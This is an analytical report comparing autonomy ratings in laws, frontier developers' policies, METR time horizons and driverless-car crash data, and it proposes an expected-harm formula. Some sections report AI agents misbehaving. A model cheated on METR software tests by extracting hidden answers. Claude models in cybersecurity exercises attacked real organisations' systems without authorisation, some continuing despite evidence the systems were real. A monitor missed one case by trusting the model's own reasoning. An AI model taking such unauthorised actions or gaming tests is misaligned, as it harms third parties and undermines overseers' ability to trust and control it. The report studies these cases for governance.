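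These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as lifts. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but sets no minimum for how many of its errors they must catch.

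### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so the framework itself sets no penalty for ignoring it.

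Singapore's framework for agentic AI treats autonomy as something an organisation can choose. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, its recommendations include limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and defining significant checkpoints that require human approval. These measures set the agent's permitted autonomy, which the organisation can change without changing the model.

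Mayer Brown (2026) lists autonomy as one of several factors in the risk assessment, alongside the field's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, and the complexity of the task. A coding agent that must ask before it deploys would rate as lower risk on autonomy, but the organisation would still have reason to restrict it if nobody could undo a bad deployment. IMDA also recognises that checkpoints can fail, and Computer Weekly quotes its warning that more capable and autonomous agents can worsen automation bias.

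### Autonomy as a threshold for frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models use autonomy mainly as a warning sign about a model's abilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, addressed whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. The October 2024 version added a checkpoint for models able to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

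The main concern since then has been AI research. If a model could do most of the work of building its successor, progress might become too fast for safety measures to keep up. The frameworks define this threshold in different ways:

- Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, covers models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, describes a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).
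- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets a "High" threshold at the equivalent of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, includes a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a similar cost.

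The developer bears the consequences of a rating. OpenAI's framework requires the company to strengthen security at a rating of High, and to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3 of its policy and now relies more on published risk reports.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold that depends on both what a model can do and what it is permitted to do. It covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. Removing a model's access could bring it back below the threshold without making it less capable.

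### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known measure of this kind of capability. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon: the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

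Pr[success] = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *β* is 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person 10 hours.

The name "time horizon" is misleading because the horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

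| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes | Not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Not given here |

The o3 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the Opus 4.5 figure comes from METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. METR released an updated set of tasks in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the resulting figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The rows are not strictly comparable because the task sets changed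 over this period.

Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could reach a policy threshold set in hours much sooner or later than the policy's writers expect, depending on where the threshold falls on the scale.

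### Why developers test with few restrictions

A developer decides whether to train or release a model before it knows every way people will use it. Customers will run the same model behind different constraints, any of which may fail, and a thief would run it without them. If tests show that an unrestricted model can't do something dangerous, the developer doesn't have to rely on any filter or reviewer to prevent it.

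Outside evaluators therefore sometimes get versions with fewer safeguards. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version. The model often cheated in METR's software tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures makes sense for measuring software skill, but they also show that the agent can get around a test's rules, which matters if people plan to rely on constraints.

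This argument works only while tests can establish what a model cannot do. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on information from Anthropic. METR's November summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.2 reported substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers. METR again considered full automation of AI research unlikely, but stressed its uncertainty.

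Developers, like carmakers, still largely classify their own products. As tests rule out less, evidence from inside the companies matters more, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is about where Naam places the company's threshold. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR did not attempt to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

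### What a threshold leaves out about ordinary use

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they reveal little about ordinary deployments. A model has the same time horizon whether a developer approves each of its commands or lets it run freely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguishes between capability and permission in describing the company's progress. It reports that OpenAI's systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

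Test scores may also overstate what agents achieve in real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours, so a 50 per cent horizon on that work would be a few hours at most, not a week. Naam calculates that an extrapolation of METR's measure gave the best models an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes there. Much of the gap comes from comparing different models, and it falls to a factor of 33 when he matches them.

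In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, although Newsroom America adds that newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

A developer can reasonably answer that a safety threshold should err on the high side, since a model that struggles with messy office work may still do well at a clearly defined attack. That is a reason to use capability to decide how to secure a model or whether to release it. It doesn't help a company that has bought access and needs to know whether its own engineers, filters and approval gates would stop a bad action.

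| Rule | Sense of autonomy | Evidence required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Capability and permission, with a monitoring condition close to retained autonomy | Proof that the car can drive itself safely and legally in particular places and circumstances | The user-in-charge is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives |
| California's permits | Capability in the statute; the maker's intended level in practice | The maker's classification, and certification of Level 4 or 5 for driverless testing | Permits at Level 3 and above; none at Level 2 |
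| EU AI Act, definition | Capability, with a very low threshold | How the system produces its outputs | The system can fall under the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Close to retained autonomy | The provider's own documented assessment | Exemption from the high-risk duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly permitted autonomy | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Human-oversight duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
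| Singapore's framework | Permitted autonomy | The organisation's own risk assessment | Recommended limits and approval checkpoints |
| Frontier developers' frameworks | Mostly autonomous capability | Tests with few restrictions, and internal evidence about the pace of research | Stronger security, risk reports or a halt to development, depending on the company |

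## Whether autonomy ratings track the risk

Laws and company policies that base duties on an autonomy rating assume that the rating is some guide to danger. Testing this requires a definition of danger that doesn't include autonomy.

### Harm that nothing stops in time

The property that matters for safety is the expected harm from an agent's choices that no constraint stops in time. For one kind of action, over a year, it is

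*H* = *N* × *b* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *u*),

where

- *N* is how many times the agent attempts that kind of action
- *b* is the share of those choices that are bad
- *m* is the share of bad choices that get past every constraint
- *S* is the average harm from a bad choice that gets through
- *u* is the share of that harm that people can undo.

A hypothetical coding agent proposes 1,000 deployments a year. Two per cent would break something, at a cost of $10,000 each, and restoring the previous version undoes 90 per cent of the harm. If the engineer lets 86 per cent of the bad deployments through, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the expected harm is $17,200 a year. A gate that let 11 per cent through would reduce it to $2,200.

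An agent that takes several kinds of action needs a separate calculation for each, because a filter may catch most of its bad emails and none of its bad payments.

The factor *m* resembles retained autonomy but covers only bad proposals, so a selective gate can lower it without taking many decisions from the agent. *H* leaves out the good an agent does, so a fair assessment compares the agent's harm with the harm that whoever would otherwise do the job would cause.

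Most ratings cover one or two of the five factors:

| Rating | Factors it covers | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | Part of *m*: whether a driver is supposed to catch mistakes | How many she catches |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Part of *m*: when the user can or must step in | What the agent can affect |
| Time horizon | Part of *b*: how often the agent fails on test tasks | Every constraint |
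| Cihon and colleagues' code scores | A limit on *S*, from tools and environment; part of *m*, from settings | Whether the settings work |
| Zheng and colleagues' permission levels | Part of *m*, and some of *u* | Which safeguard an agent at A3 relies on |
| Intervention counts | Part of *N*, and how often people step in | Bad choices that nobody noticed |

None of them includes a tested value of *m*.

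### The argument that autonomy brings risk

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control. They collected claims about agents from surveys, case studies and news articles, and grouped them under 14 values. They judged how moving up their five levels of autonomy affects each value. They concluded that risk rises with autonomy for nine values, including safety, security and privacy, and that autonomy brings both benefits and risks for the other five, including efficiency.

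Part of their reasoning is that errors accumulate over many steps, and that individually safe actions can combine into something harmful. They also think that an agent at the top level, which writes and runs its own code, is different in kind from agents at the lower levels. Developers control the code that lower-level agents can use, so they can, for example, block those agents from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes new code may create security problems that nobody thought to block.

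Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly reported that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is a strong argument for a human gate where *S* is enormous and *u* is zero. But an officer who saw only the faulty system's output would have had much less reason to doubt it.

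One weakness of the argument is that its scale combines autonomy with reach, meaning the systems, data and money an agent can affect. An agent at the fifth level asks for less help than one at the fourth, but it can also run any code it can write. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. That danger comes from the connection, and it exists at any level where nobody checks the payments properly.

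Other work on the same side has this problem too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which concerns agents that run computer networks, proposes the rule that "autonomy raises failure severity". At the bottom of its scale, the main damage is wasted time and misleading explanations, while at the top it is unsafe changes and delayed recovery. But agents at the bottom can only read data and those at the top can change the network, and that alone could explain the difference. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) finds that greater autonomy changes the form of security risks as well as their size, but its most autonomous agents are also the ones that take irreversible actions.

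*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives a better reason for measuring autonomy separately. Two equally capable systems can carry very different risks, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of a single misuse or malfunction. An agent that works for days may build on an early mistake many times before anyone checks its work. The proposal also scores the field of use separately, so a system for biological design gets a higher tier than a general-purpose system with the same capability.

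### Reach, reversibility and the quality of the gate

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, separate how much an agent does without people from what it can perceive and affect. They call the second dimension agency and divide it into five levels. At the lowest level, an agent only reasons about text somebody gives it. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to reverse, such as a draft case note, and at the fifth, it can make payments or file final documents.

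Their main example of safe autonomy is an agent that continually scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Nobody approves its steps, but it cannot alter any official record. The contrasting example is a powerful tool that updates records or sends formal notices only when a person triggers each step. The first agent has the higher autonomy rating, but in most offices its mistakes would do less damage. They could still cause harm, for example if a lawyer relied on a briefing that left out a new law.

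Safin and Balta argue that autonomy matters because people have fewer chances to correct a highly autonomous agent, so designers should give it less reach.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many dangerous actions the human reviewer stops. Removing a reviewer who lets 86 per cent of them through raises expected harm by about 16 per cent, while removing one who lets only 1 per cent through multiplies it by 100. If the reviewer also slows the agent down, removing her raises *N* as well. But *S* can vary even more than this, since a bad internal note may waste a few minutes and a bad command to a chemical plant may kill people.

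### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the best evidence on a system rated highly autonomous, because their makers must report crashes and their crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the 3.77 for human drivers.

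Waymo counts every such crash, whoever was at fault. The figure for human drivers comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

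Without this last adjustment, the reduction would be about three-quarters. The result doesn't depend heavily on the adjustment, because Waymo doesn't make it for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and the reduction there is also 82 per cent. For serious injuries it is 95 per cent. The cars have not yet driven far enough to support a separate conclusion about deaths.

All of these figures come from the company that sells the rides. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the safety record separately for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent. By this count, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower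 than human drivers' in the same areas (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent).

The 68 per cent includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81 per cent reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure but based on only 14 Waymo crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

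The check isn't fully independent, since it uses Waymo's mileage and companies' own descriptions of their crashes. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison is with how people actually drive, not how well a careful person could drive. Both analyses also leave out freeways, where California has since barred Waymo from driving.

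Even with these limits, the evidence counts against a simple rule that risk rises with autonomy. A car with no driver to correct it can injure people less often than a car with a human in full control, if it makes few bad choices on the roads where it operates. This doesn't show that Level 4 cars are safe in general. Cruise's cars were also Level 4, and in 2023 one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because they lacked suitable mileage data.

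### Supervised cars and missing data

If risk simply rose with autonomy, supervised Level 2 cars should crash less often than driverless ones. US data can't settle whether they do, because the reporting rules differ by level. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before. For a Level 2 system, the crash must involve a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag or a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist. For Levels 3 to 5, a tow or property damage above a set amount is also enough.

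Companies also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes, so a company with better records may appear to have more dangerous cars. Driverless cars usually record a crash in detail and report it to their operator. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send their maker little or no data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month.

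The regulator doesn't collect mileage or the number of cars in use either. Suppose one maker's cars have 50 crashes over a billion miles and another's have 10 over 50 million. The first maker would report five times as many crashes but have a quarter of the crash rate. NHTSA warns that the reports are not statistically representative, but they are still useful for finding defects, which is their purpose.

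Other evidence gives little support to the idea that supervision makes partial automation safe. IIHS (2024) found little sign in crash records and insurance data that Level 2 systems prevent crashes. Some Nissan cars with such a system did crash less on motorways, but they also crashed less on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it, so the system was probably not the reason. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that drivers lose attention because supervising a car is monotonous, and that many trust the technology too much. In the formula, the driver is a gate, and nobody has measured its *m* well.

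### Tests that were connected to the internet

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the agents' real constraints were weaker than the stated ones. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers cybersecurity exercises in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human input along the way. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have.

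An evaluator who read the description of the exercises would have rated the agents' autonomy high and their risk very low, because a sealed simulation contains nothing to harm. The autonomy rating would have been right, but the evaluator would have been wrong about what the agents could reach. Correcting that mistake would have raised *S* from almost nothing to serious damage without changing the autonomy rating. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

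The models' choices mattered too. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to the environment as a simulation. By September it had concluded that they had interpreted the evidence selectively and pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers restarted the runs at various points with altered evidence:

- Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
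- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised this.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised that the systems were real. In most of the restarted runs it continued, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

In a simulated version of its own case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. So *b* can differ greatly between models with the same permissions and autonomy level. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real situations because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

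Anthropic also tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. A gate that relies on an agent's own explanation may therefore fail when the agent's reasoning is wrong.

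The case partly supports both sides of the argument about autonomy. Proper isolation would have prevented the harm, however independently the models worked. But a person who checked in every hour might have noticed the problem, and nobody did. Anthropic did not identify one January incident until August. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

Knowing what an agent can actually access isn't enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

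### A higher-rated agent that does less harm

The formula shows how autonomy levels can rank the risks of two agents in the wrong order. A company might have one agent that sorts invoices into folders and another that pays suppliers. Nobody approves the sorter's actions, but an automatic check catches half of its mistakes. A manager must approve each payment and catches 40 per cent of the bad ones.

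| | Invoice sorter | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' level | L5 (user observes) | L4 (user approves) |
| Actions a year (*N*) | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Bad choices (*b*) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Bad choices that get through (*m*) | 50% | 60% |
| Harm from each (*S*) | $50 | $20,000 |
| Harm that people can undo (*u*) | 90% | 25% |
| **Expected harm a year (*H*)** | **$2,500** | **$90,000** |

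The payment agent has a lower autonomy level than the other agent, acts less often and makes a smaller share of bad choices, but its expected harm is 36 times as high. The manager would have to catch over 98 per cent of the bad payments to make the two agents' expected harm equal.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument still holds for each agent separately. If the company removed the manager, the payment agent would move up to L5 and its expected harm would rise to $150,000. An autonomy level can therefore be a reasonable guide to how risk changes when one agent gets more freedom and everything else stays the same, but it is a poor way to compare the risk of agents with different jobs.

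### A profile instead of a level

A company could replace the single level with a short profile of what would happen if the agent chose badly. The entries below are invented examples for a coding agent.

| Entry | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What the agent can affect, confirmed by tests from inside its environment | One online shop and its customer database; no route to the payment system |
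| Strength of each gate | The share of planted dangerous actions that the gate stops, and of harmless ones that it blocks | Classifier: 90% and 1%; engineer: 30% and 5% |
| Time to intervene | How soon harm begins, and how long people need to notice and stop it | Customers are affected after 5 minutes; the engineer needs 12 |
| Reversibility | What people can undo, how fast and at what cost | Code: 10 minutes; deleted orders: only from last night's backup |

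The profile shows that an engineer would stop this agent seven minutes too late to protect the first customers, while an autonomy level would record only that she can stop it. The profile should also include a test of all the gates together, because a second gate adds little if it misses the same actions as the first.

The profile leaves out how often the agent acts and how often it chooses badly. Operators can usually count actions from their logs. The rate of bad choices is harder to estimate because it can change with a new task, a new model or an attacker's message. A company therefore has good reason to know what its constraints would do whatever that rate is.

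Some existing schemes account for part of the risk. The twelve scores in Liu and colleagues' risk framework include reach, the scale of potential harm and reversibility, but not a tested failure rate for each gate. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent's impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. But its benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation, so the lack of confirmation raises both scores.

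Reversibility is hard to measure. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated the reversibility of 536 agent tools on a five-level scale. Their ratings differed from labels based on the tools' own annotations for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. When an AI-assisted reviewer rated 148 tools, only 75 of the ratings matched theirs. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, but Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files and databases show that it also depends on whether somebody saved the earlier state and on what has changed since.

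Rating autonomy can be worth the effort. In recorded runs, a gate based on these ratings paused the relevant action for approval in all 29 runs with an attributable attack, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing did so in 18. The ratings added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But many systems would score poorly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to reverse an agent's past decisions was the rarest capability. The ability to undo effects outside the system, such as payments, is even rarer.

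If a gate stops all 100 planted actions in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 planted actions without a miss. The company would have to repeat the tests after a significant change to the model, the tools or the staff. Publishing the results would also show attackers which gate was weakest.

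The best argument for simple levels is that a regulator can apply them before anyone has gathered test results, as NHTSA does when it sets stricter reporting rules for Levels 3 to 5. Mitchell and colleagues want wider use of levels because levels would help developers and users understand what a system can do. Even Liu and colleagues' framework assigns each agent one risk tier, with a matching set of recommended controls. Any single high score puts an agent in the top tier, so that averaging can't hide a severe danger. An autonomy level of L5 also puts an agent in the top tier, so the agent that only reads new legislation would be in the same tier as one that makes irreversible payments.

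A level and a profile are also useful to different people. A driver can tell from her car's SAE level, a single digit, whether she must watch the road. An insurer deciding what to charge to insure a payment agent needs a profile that shows how many bad payments the manager catches and how much of the money the company can recover.
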